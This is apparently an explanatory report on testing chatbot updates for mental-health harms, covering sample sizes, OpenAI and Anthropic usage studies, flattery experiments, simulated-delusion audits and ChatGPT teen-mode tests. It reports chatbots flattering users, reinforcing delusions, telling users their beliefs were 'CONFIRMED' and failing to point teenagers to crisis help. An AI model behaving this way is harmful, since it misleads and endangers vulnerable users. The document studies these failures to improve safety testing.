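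The case that the warning caused a wave of suicides therefore looks weak, although national trends have too many causes to rule out some harm. These trends also can't show how the drugs affect individual patients. Later reviews of trials in young people disagree about whether antidepressants increase suicidality. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* cites one review that found a risk ratio of 1.58 (1.02 to 2.45), and several that found no significant increase except with venlafaxine.

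Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Gibbons, one of the critics, has been an expert witness for drug companies, and two people who helped produce the FDA's evidence co-wrote the *Regulation* reply. But even researchers with no stake couldn't settle how the drugs affect high-risk patients without large randomised trials that admit such patients and ask everyone about suicidal thoughts in the same way.

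### Lessons for chatbot tests

The FDA's analysis is good news for a company whose testers are healthier than its users, because it shows that such a group can still reveal a serious harm. The young people in the trials still had some risk, and the drugs affected enough of them for the effect to be noticed. A chatbot that encourages delusions might likewise affect some testers who have only a mild tendency towards delusion.

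To find a harm this way, a company would need comparison groups and a fixed definition of a crisis. It could then pool tests that were each too small to show anything, as the FDA did. It would also need to keep records of tests that seemed to show no harm, since 23 of the 24 antidepressant trials would have looked unremarkable on their own.

Pooling is harder with chatbots, however. A pill keeps the same composition for decades, so trials from different years can test the same drug. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly within a year, and a harm that appeared in one version might be absent from the next. Pooling makes most sense for a feature that several versions share, such as memory of past conversations.

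The company should be more cautious about the size or direction of an effect, because a new version could slightly bother most people while protecting a few from serious harm. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5 only on people without delusions, those testers would have noticed that it was less warm than GPT-4o and benefited little from its firmer response to delusional thinking. On average, they could have preferred GPT-4o, the more dangerous model, as Weisberg, Hayden and Pontes's argument would predict.

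A company might also exclude vulnerable people deliberately, for the same safety and liability reasons. But people turned away from a test can usually keep using the current chatbot, so excluding them doesn't remove them from risk. TORDIA suggests a better arrangement, in which vulnerable people consent to join, each gets a version the company has reason to think is safe, and someone checks on them every week. That would still be a poor way to test a version the company already suspects of encouraging suicide.

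Chat logs give companies one advantage over drug researchers, who have to rely on what patients remember and choose to tell them. A company can search every tester's conversations for signs of a crisis, whether or not the tester reports one. But the logs won't show what someone does after closing the app, and a person hiding suicidal thoughts from the chatbot may leave no sign.

Drug regulators could also respond to an uncertain risk by warning doctors, who know their patients and can see them again after a week. Most chatbot users have nobody who follows them this way, so if a test suggests that a new model endangers a small group, the company itself has to change the model or find another way to protect those users.

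## How many testers it takes to see dependence and crisis among ChatGPT users

The FDA had to pool 24 antidepressant trials to clearly see a harm that affected only a few patients in a hundred. Mental health crises seem much rarer than that among ChatGPT users in any one week, so a company would need far more testers to notice a change. Milder attachment to a chatbot is more common, and a small group of early testers has already alerted OpenAI to it.

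### The testers who said they would miss ChatGPT

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated advanced voice mode, which let people talk with ChatGPT aloud in a voice that sighed and paused for breath. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers with early access said "thank you" to it more often and, when testing ended, told it "I'll miss you". Wccftech's *OpenAI Asks ChatGPT-4o Users Not To Develop Feelings For It* quotes a similar remark, "This is our last day together", from OpenAI's safety document for the model. Such remarks seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it wanted to know what might develop over longer periods. Voice mode prompted the company's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being.

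OpenAI's safety document, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), describes the outside testers as red teamers, so they were not volunteers from the general public. More than 100 people took part between March and June 2024, and in the last phase 65 of them used voice mode in the real iPhone app. OpenAI asked them to look into many risks, including people's tendency to treat the model as human, so some may have tried affectionate phrases to see how it would reply. OpenAI also wrote that more diverse users, with more varied needs, would help it define this risk.

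Still, the testers gave OpenAI a good reason to find out how often people talked to ChatGPT this way, and who they were.

### What OpenAI and MIT learned about heavy users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers recruited American adults through CloudResearch, an online service that supplies research participants, and paid them $100 for finishing. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

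Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (feeling a need for it and distress without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life).

People who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, had less contact with others, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The average differences were small. Dependence, for example, was 0.10 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale for each standard deviation of extra daily use. When the researchers divided participants into ten groups by total use, the heaviest users had statistically significant falls in contact with others and rises in dependence and problematic use.

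The experiment can't show that long use caused these changes, because people chose how long to talk. Those who had less contact with others at the start used the chatbot slightly more.

The researchers assigned voice and text at random, and the results did not support the suspicion that a lifelike voice makes people dependent. When they adjusted for time spent, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. The adjustment may hide part of voice's effect, since people used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for only 4.4. But the early testers all had voice mode, so their remarks could not have shown whether the voice caused any dependence.

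In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search conversations outside the experiment for emotional signs, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot using a pet name. Most of these signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The researchers suggest that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. If OpenAI had compared volunteers for voice mode with everyone else, it could easily have blamed voice mode for a difference in who chose it.

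The same paper covers a survey and a longer analysis of conversations. Both compared heavy users, defined as the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on any given day, with a random sample of voice users. In November 2024, OpenAI invited both groups to answer 11 questions in a pop-up window, and 4,076 people did. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group felt this way. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so the survey missed people who used only the app.

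For the conversation analysis, software sorted more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority almost never showed most of the signs. The top tenth of users for each sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over periods of up to three months, most users changed little, but a few became steadily more emotional. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the change.

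| | Experiment | Survey | Conversation analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 981 paid recruits | 4,076 voice users who chose to answer | About 6,000 heavy voice users, plus a random comparison group |
| Period | 28 days | One questionnaire | Up to three months |
| Evidence of how people felt | Repeated questionnaires | One set of answers | Only what they told ChatGPT |
| Could show cause and effect | For voice and topic, but not for time spent | No | No |
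| Included very heavy users | No | Yes, if they answered | Yes |

The experiment was particularly unlikely to show a crisis. Its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas people in the Times's cases used ChatGPT for many hours a day. Average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 out of 5. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row or did not complete a weekly questionnaire within 72 hours, and a person in crisis might well do either.

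Some research reported in 2026 began with people who had already come to harm. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Such a study can show what happens in these conversations without waiting for a case to turn up among testers. But because it looks only at delusional users, it can't show how common they are or how many would have become ill without using a chatbot.

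### OpenAI's estimates of how common crises are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Some users are in more than one group.

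ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was 560,000 people and 0.15% was 1.2 million. With the one billion weekly users of August 2026, the same rates would mean 700,000 and 1.5 million people. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates, and it warned that later rates might not be comparable because its methods keep changing.

The estimates are rough, partly because software that looks for something rare will also flag some people who don't have it. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,900, those mistakes would account for half of the 0.07%. But it would also miss anyone who became ill without showing it in a conversation.

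The estimates also don't show how many crises ChatGPT causes. People with psychosis use chatbots too, and many of those 560,000 people might have been ill whatever ChatGPT told them. OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced the more flattering GPT-4o, so the rates might have been higher a few months earlier.

Critics said such small percentages could give the wrong impression. Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told reporters that 0.07% is "actually quite significant" at population scale, according to Arise News. OpenAI told the BBC it agreed that the percentage represents a meaningful number of people, MyJoyOnline reports.

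Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range is compatible with the 0.07% figure, since most people who are prone to delusions won't show signs of psychosis in a particular week. It suggests that a bad model could harm far more people than are in crisis at any one time.

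### From one case to a measurable increase

If a share p of users shows signs of a crisis in a week, the chance that n representative testers include at least one such person is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For psychosis or mania, p is 0.0007, so the chance of at least one case among 1,000 testers is 1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%. If volunteers have half the usual rate, the chance falls to about 30%. If people with psychotic disorders were as underrepresented among testers as they were in the Danish health survey, it would be about 22%.

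The chance of detecting a change is much smaller. Suppose a new version doubles the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, and the company randomly assigns testers to the old or new version. The number it needs on each version is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates with the old and new versions. The 7.85 comes from the common standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (the test's power) and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (its significance level). The formula gives about 34,000 testers per version.

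| Signs in a given week | Chance of at least one case among 1,000 testers | Testers for a 95% chance of one case | Testers per version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania, if volunteers have half the usual rate (0.035%) | 30% | 8,600 | 67,000 |
| Psychosis or mania (0.07%) | 50% | 4,300 | 34,000 |
| Suicidal planning, or heightened attachment (0.15%) | 78% | 2,000 | 16,000 |

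The same formula helps explain why single antidepressant trials revealed so little. Detecting the rise in suicidal thoughts or behaviour from 2% to 4% would have required about 1,100 patients on the drug and 1,100 on placebo, roughly twelve times as many as the average trial had.

Suppose the company has only 1,000 testers, 500 on each version, and the new version doubles the rate of psychosis or mania. The company should expect 0.35 cases on the old version and 0.7 on the new. In about 44% of such tests, both versions would have the same number of cases, usually none. In about 16%, the old version would have more cases, so the safer version would look worse.

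Finding no cases is weak reassurance too. If none of 1,000 representative testers has a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would be 3 million people among a billion users.

A single case can still be useful if the transcript shows that the model behaved dangerously. But if the model responded well, one case reveals little, because some testers will have crises whichever version they use.

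If heightened attachment affects 0.15% of people in a week, a group of 100 has only about a 14% chance of including anyone affected. The voice-mode testers' "I'll miss you" was therefore more likely politeness or mild fondness than the kind of attachment OpenAI later counted.

Dependence can be easier to study than crisis because a questionnaire gives every tester a score. A company needs only about 390 people per version to detect an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The month-long experiment had about 330 people in each of its text, neutral voice and expressive voice groups, so it could detect modest average effects.

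The experiment was far too small to detect a serious effect on a few people. If a new version raised dependence by one point in 1% of users and didn't affect anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.01 points. Given how much scores varied in the experiment, a company would need roughly 84,000 testers per version to detect that increase. If it could identify the 1% beforehand and test only them, about ten per version might be enough.

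### Harm that takes weeks to develop

These calculations assume the new version has its full effect during the test. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people became caught up in ChatGPT for only a few hours, while for others the effects lasted weeks or months.

ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery, and his delusion lasted nearly a month. A two-week test that began on the same day would have ended while he still believed ChatGPT. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed Brooks's transcripts with his permission and found that they ran to more than a million words. He also found that OpenAI's own safety software repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so a company that ran such software on testers' conversations might have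 noticed the problem before Brooks did.

If an effect builds gradually, ending a test early greatly increases the number of testers needed. Suppose a new version will eventually double the weekly rate of psychosis or mania, but has had only part of this effect when the company takes its measurements:

| Share of the effect that has developed | Weekly rate on the new version | Testers per version |
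|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14% | 34,000 |
| Half | 0.105% | 112,000 |
| A quarter | 0.0875% | 400,000 |

The numbers rise so quickly because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A very short test is even worse if the harm takes time to begin, because no number of testers can reveal a harm that hasn't yet happened to any of them.

A longer test also gives more people time to have a crisis. Over four weeks, the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania in at least one week could be from 0.07%, if the same people show them every week, to 0.28%, if different people do each week. The true figure is probably between the two, because episodes of psychosis often last longer than a week. At 0.28%, the company would have a 94% chance of at least one case among 1,000 representative testers, and would need about 8,400 testers per version to detect a doubling of that share.

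But only 39% of those who enrolled in the month-long experiment finished it, even with a $100 reward. At that rate, a company would have to enrol about 87,000 people per version to finish with 34,000. It could lose fewer by setting looser rules and by continuing to check on people who stop answering questionnaires. Phang and colleagues warn that even 28 days may be too short to measure changes in emotional well-being.

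A tester who joins after months with a flattering model may have a crisis in the first few days that has little to do with the new version. Random assignment should divide such testers fairly evenly between versions, but their crises still make it harder to see a difference between the versions.

OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT has difficulty recognising risk that becomes clear only over time, because the signs can be subtle and spread across many ordinary messages. It has tried adding safety summaries to help. In its internal testing, people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. If OpenAI had asked only which replies people liked, it would have had no reason to add them.

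### Recruiting people at higher risk

A company can reduce these numbers by recruiting people who are more likely to have a crisis. Suppose everyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania comes from the 5% to 15% of people who are prone to delusions. The weekly rate in that group would then be between 0.47% and 1.4%, instead of 0.07%. A test that recruited only from this group would need between 210 and 640 people for a 95% chance of including at least one case, instead of 4,300. It would also need far fewer people to detect a doubling:

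| Testers | Rate on old → new version | Testers per version | Expected cases, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative users | 0.07% → 0.14% | 34,000 | 24 and 47 |
| Delusion-prone people, if they are 15% of users | 0.47% → 0.93% | 5,000 | 23 and 47 |
| Delusion-prone people, if they are 5% of users | 1.4% → 2.8% | 1,600 | 23 and 46 |

The figures are optimistic because a questionnaire won't identify everyone at risk. If only half of the cases came from the group it recruited, the company would need about twice as many testers from that group and would learn nothing about the other half of the cases.

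Choosing people by past diagnosis could leave out even more. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people having their first episode. Even a company that recruited everyone with a previous episode would have reached at most 39% of these patients. This suggests that a company should ask about unusual beliefs as well as past illness. It doesn't prove that people without a previous episode are at greater risk, since there are many more of them.

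A more serious difficulty is that recruiting people at higher risk greatly reduces the number of testers needed, but hardly changes the number of crises needed to detect a doubling (last column of the table). In each case, the company would have to let about 70 people show signs of psychosis or mania, about 23 of them because of the new version. Even with weekly checks by clinicians, it would be hard to justify waiting for that many people to become ill.

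A better measure would be something that happens earlier and more often, such as whether the model agrees with a delusion when a user expresses one. OpenAI tests for this before release with a stored set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. Detecting a fall from 92% to 85% would take only about 320 conversations per version and would put no real person at risk.

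Even one well-informed tester can find dangerous replies this way. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI policy researcher Gretchen Krueger asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

However, tests built on stored conversations cover only the situations somebody thought to include, and good replies don't guarantee good outcomes. Experts can also disagree about what a good reply is. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The MIT lab that worked on the month-long experiment later found that GPT-5 did much better than its predecessor in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

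A company could find out what happens to real users by looking for signs of crisis in an ordinary A/B test. Two groups of 34,000 are impractical for most volunteer programmes, but they would be only about one in 15,000 of ChatGPT's users. When OpenAI tested the flattering update of April 2025, its investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so a larger test would not have helped them find such crises.

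Consent would still be a problem. Phang and colleagues believe users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose whether to join. A company that follows this principle would again be studying volunteers, and would have to account for how they differ from other users.

With or without volunteers, the company would also need people to read the conversations that its software flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages across all of ChatGPT. But in a test with 34,000 people on each version, software that flagged people at OpenAI's estimated rates would identify only about 70 in a week if the new version doubled the rate. Clinicians could read all of their flagged conversations and contact anyone who seemed to be in danger.

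## Whether testers can recognise the harm that flattery does

Clinicians can read the conversations that software flags, but a volunteer phase depends mainly on testers to say what is wrong. A tester can easily report that a chatbot opens every reply with a compliment, but would find it much harder to notice that the compliments have changed their judgement, because they would have to rely on that same judgement. If most people can't detect this change, even a cohort that perfectly matches the target population could give a harmful model good reviews.

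### What flattery did to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users.

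In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a chatbot that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and what they thought of the advice. The table shows how much flattery changed each rating:

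| | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

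Flattery made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, yet they had a higher opinion of the advice. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair".

No participant could have reported the main result, because the harm was a difference between two groups that only the researchers could see. Each person in the live chat talked to one chatbot and couldn't know how they would have felt after talking to the other. Someone who had talked to the flattering chatbot would have felt that they had asked for advice and turned out to be right.

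A company could find this effect with a fairly small cohort if it asked the right questions. To detect a difference between two averages, by the same standards as for crisis rates, the number of testers needed on each version is about:

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The margins of error in the live-chat experiment imply standard deviations of roughly 1.6 points for belief in being right, 1.9 for willingness to repair the relationship and 1.4 for the quality rating. The company would therefore need about 40 testers per version to detect the change in how right people felt, and about 240 to detect the change in their willingness to repair the relationship. But it would need only about 150 to detect that testers rated the flattering version more highly. A company that only asked testers to rate the model could therefore detect that preference and choose the more harmful version.

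Flattery had much the same effects whatever people's age, gender or personality, but it affected people more strongly if they saw the adviser as more objective. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, it also had a larger effect on how right people felt if they had positive attitudes to AI. People who volunteer to test a chatbot probably like AI more than average. If this pattern holds, testing with volunteers would overstate the average effect of flattery on judgement, although volunteers might also be slower to suspect the chatbot. The company could measure testers' attitudes to AI and correct for them.

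Scepticism gave people little protection. In one experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People who thought they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less, but it changed their judgement just as much. A tester may therefore sincerely report being sceptical of the chatbot's praise and still be influenced by it.

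The experiments probably overstate the effect of a typical model update. They compared a chatbot that endorsed people's actions with one that disapproved of them, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. A neutral comparison was difficult because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. An update that makes a mildly flattering model more flattering would presumably have a smaller effect. Participants also answered straight after reading or chatting, so we don't know whether they later apologised. In the live chat, some people may have been in the right.

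Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, so a cohort of volunteers with no especially vulnerable members could still show this milder harm if the company measured it. But the experiments don't show what flattery does to someone in a crisis. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked about fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress.

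### How users rated conversations that may have misled them

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential", with the word "potential" included because a single conversation rarely shows whether the user came to harm.

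A smaller model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of these dangers. People also rated a sample, and more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of theirs. That is a fairly loose standard, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would meet it.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In some of the worst cases, Claude told users who believed they were prophets or under surveillance that their beliefs were "CONFIRMED". About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

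At these rates, a test with 1,000 testers who each had ten conversations would produce about eight conversations with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. This assumes that testers talk about the same things as other users, which a cohort of programmers would not. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations.

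Even if these conversations took place in a test, the testers might not complain about them. Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which sends it to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers received a thumbs-up more often than average. The same tendency among users misled OpenAI in its A/B test of HH.

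Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then told Claude "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The method partly explains the lower ratings, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to rate it highly. Still, the ratings suggest that users can recognise bad advice once they have seen its results.

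Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, even though some seemed to have ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, nearly three times the 0.018% with signs that a user had acted against their own values, which users tended to complain about. These figures cover only the cases the researchers could see, so they would leave out anyone who regretted sending a message but didn't return to tell Claude.

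A company could improve on a thumbs-up by asking again later. If a tester had asked for relationship advice, the company could ask a week later whether they had followed it and were glad they did. Like the weekly questions in TORDIA, this would aim to find harm that people don't mention unprompted. It should reveal messages that testers regret sending, but a person who still believes in a conspiracy would say that the chatbot had opened their eyes. To detect that kind of harm, the company would need someone else's view, perhaps that of a clinician or a friend the tester named at the start.

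Anthropic's data have weaknesses besides self-selected raters. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less flattering one. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their troubles, or different people had started giving ratings. A company that ran a volunteer phase before every update would have the same difficulty if different people joined each time.

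Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a program that learns to predict which replies people prefer and helps to train chatbots. They collected 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement, then had the preference model choose among them. It chose harmful replies about as often as random selection would have, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. One explanation is that the people whose preferences it learned from don't reliably disfavour such replies.

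### Judging advice on somebody else's behalf

If testers can't recognise what a model is doing to them, a company could ask them whether the model's advice would be safe for someone else. Kempermann and colleagues' results suggest that the testers' judgements would depend on how much they know about that person. Their AI judge scored the same replies about two points lower after reading a highly vulnerable user's profile.

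A tester who has no specific user in mind is in much the same position as the judge without a profile. The generic score was accurate or slightly too cautious for low-vulnerability users. Ordinary testers might therefore judge advice well for people like themselves and have no reason to suspect that they are misjudging it for others.

Vulnerable users might mention enough about themselves for the chatbot to adapt its advice. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. In one version, they added the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety. In another, they added the facts that regular chatbot users, 100 for each topic, ranked as the ones they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap between the generic score and the score with a profile. Testers who were shown real questions from vulnerable users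 might therefore still miss some dangerous replies, because even a fairly detailed question may leave out what makes the reply dangerous.

The lack of human checks on the judge, OpenAI's o3 model, remains a weakness. The researchers argue that similar results for three chatbots, and for both health and finance, make the findings more credible. But o3 scored all of them, so the gap would be just as consistent if o3 marked down almost any advice once it read that a user was fragile.

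The profiles may also exaggerate the problem. They came from people recruited online who held a postgraduate degree and said they had worked in health care or finance. The researchers asked them to describe highly vulnerable clients as having several problems that made each other worse, then selected the three best profiles for each topic and level of vulnerability. Many vulnerable users have only one such problem, and the advice may be less dangerous for them.

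A company could still use the result by giving testers profiles to read before they judge a reply, or by recruiting people who already know what to look for, such as nurses on an eating disorder ward. People who have recovered from a delusion that a chatbot encouraged might be particularly good at this, since they remember what persuaded them. All of these testers would be better at recognising familiar dangers than new ones.

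Researchers can also give models real questions and have a separate judge grade the replies. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) built a set of 3,077 real questions on sensitive subjects such as health, money and law, and used an AI judge to assess replies from three leading models. Flattery and poor handling of vulnerable groups were among the most common failures, and letting the models search the web didn't consistently help. With real questions, nobody has to imagine what users might ask. But volunteer bias is still possible, because some of the questions came from people who had agreed to share their conversations while using ChatGPT for free. The judge also has no information about users beyond what they wrote, so it could miss the danger in the recovering teenager's question about losing weight.

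### Simulated users with delusions

Researchers can also replace the user with another AI model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2 play someone drawn into conspiracy theories, psychosis or mania, or pseudoscience. They tried each of 14 opening messages on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers. This produced 56 conversations, each with 20 chatbot replies. On the website, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

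Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours: flattery, escalating the drama, reinforcing a delusion and giving harmful advice. They also looked for four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, with stronger examples weighted more heavily. GPT-5 was clearly safer, but it still flattered the simulated user and rarely pushed back. The two models suggested outside help about equally often but at different times, and GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth reply. A test that stopped after five minutes would therefore have overrated GPT-4o. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) similarly reports that chatbots handled mental health much worse in long conversations than in short ones.

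Tests through the API did not reliably show what ordinary users see. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API than on the website. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Most automated tests use an API because it is cheaper and faster, so their results may not apply to the app or website. Volunteers who try a new version in the ordinary app avoid this problem.

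The graders' disagreements also bear on whether testers can recognise flattery. The research assistants had a written list of behaviours and no personal stake in the conversation, yet the correlation between their scores for individual behaviours was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The main results were the same whichever assistant's grades the researchers used, because many small disagreements averaged out. But a volunteer reading a single reply has no other scores to average, and may be the person the reply praises.

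The researchers ran the audit's website tests in ChatGPT's temporary mode so that one conversation would not affect the next. The tests therefore couldn't show how ChatGPT responds to someone it has talked to for months and whose beliefs it remembers. The 14 conversations for each model and interface were enough to detect large differences but not rare failures.

### Accounts that posed as teenagers

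Common Sense Media used human testers who pretended to be teenagers. Its Youth AI Safety Institute began testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for accounts that it knows or believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. After the launch, the institute repeated its tests, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts.

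For the crisis tests in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 messages about mental health should lead ChatGPT to recommend a crisis line, a professional or another medical resource. This is better than relying on what testers happen to notice, because a missing recommendation counts as a failure even if the tester found the reply comforting.

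Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports the institute's results for messages that warranted a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a crisis line in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. It recommended a particular kind of professional in 68% before and 58% after. After the launch, more than a quarter of replies recommended none of the resources the psychiatrists considered necessary. ChatGPT did encourage teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often, and it refused sexual roleplay. The institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

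The Youth AI Safety Institute can't be sure that the new teen mode caused these changes, because it ran one set of tests after the other and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. It also did not calculate how often its graders agreed. The institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that its funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

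OpenAI has promised to alert parents if their child's conversations suggest serious danger. To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played one of four characters on each. One character was Priya, a 13-year-old with depression who asked how to cut herself more deeply. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert. In its broader testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts that had discussed sensitive subjects for weeks. It concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

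Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. This could explain why some of the new accounts produced no alerts, but others had been linked for longer. If OpenAI's system takes account of history, a new account is a poor way to test how it treats a teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year, although it shows what happens to one who has just joined.

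Test accounts raise the same difficulty with age. OpenAI tries to recognise teenagers who have registered as adults from the age of the account, when they are active, how they use ChatGPT and what they talk about. Testers using adult accounts sent about 1,000 messages over a week on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and ChatGPT never switched them to the teen mode. A tester's week-old account may not look much like a real 13-year-old's, so the system could work better for real teenagers. But testers also repeatedly said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged it in a reply without changing the account, which is harder to excuse.

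Real volunteers would be useful here because their accounts already have a history. A teenager who joined a test with a parent's consent could show whether ChatGPT recognises their age, and wouldn't have to discuss self-harm to do so.

### From bad replies to harm

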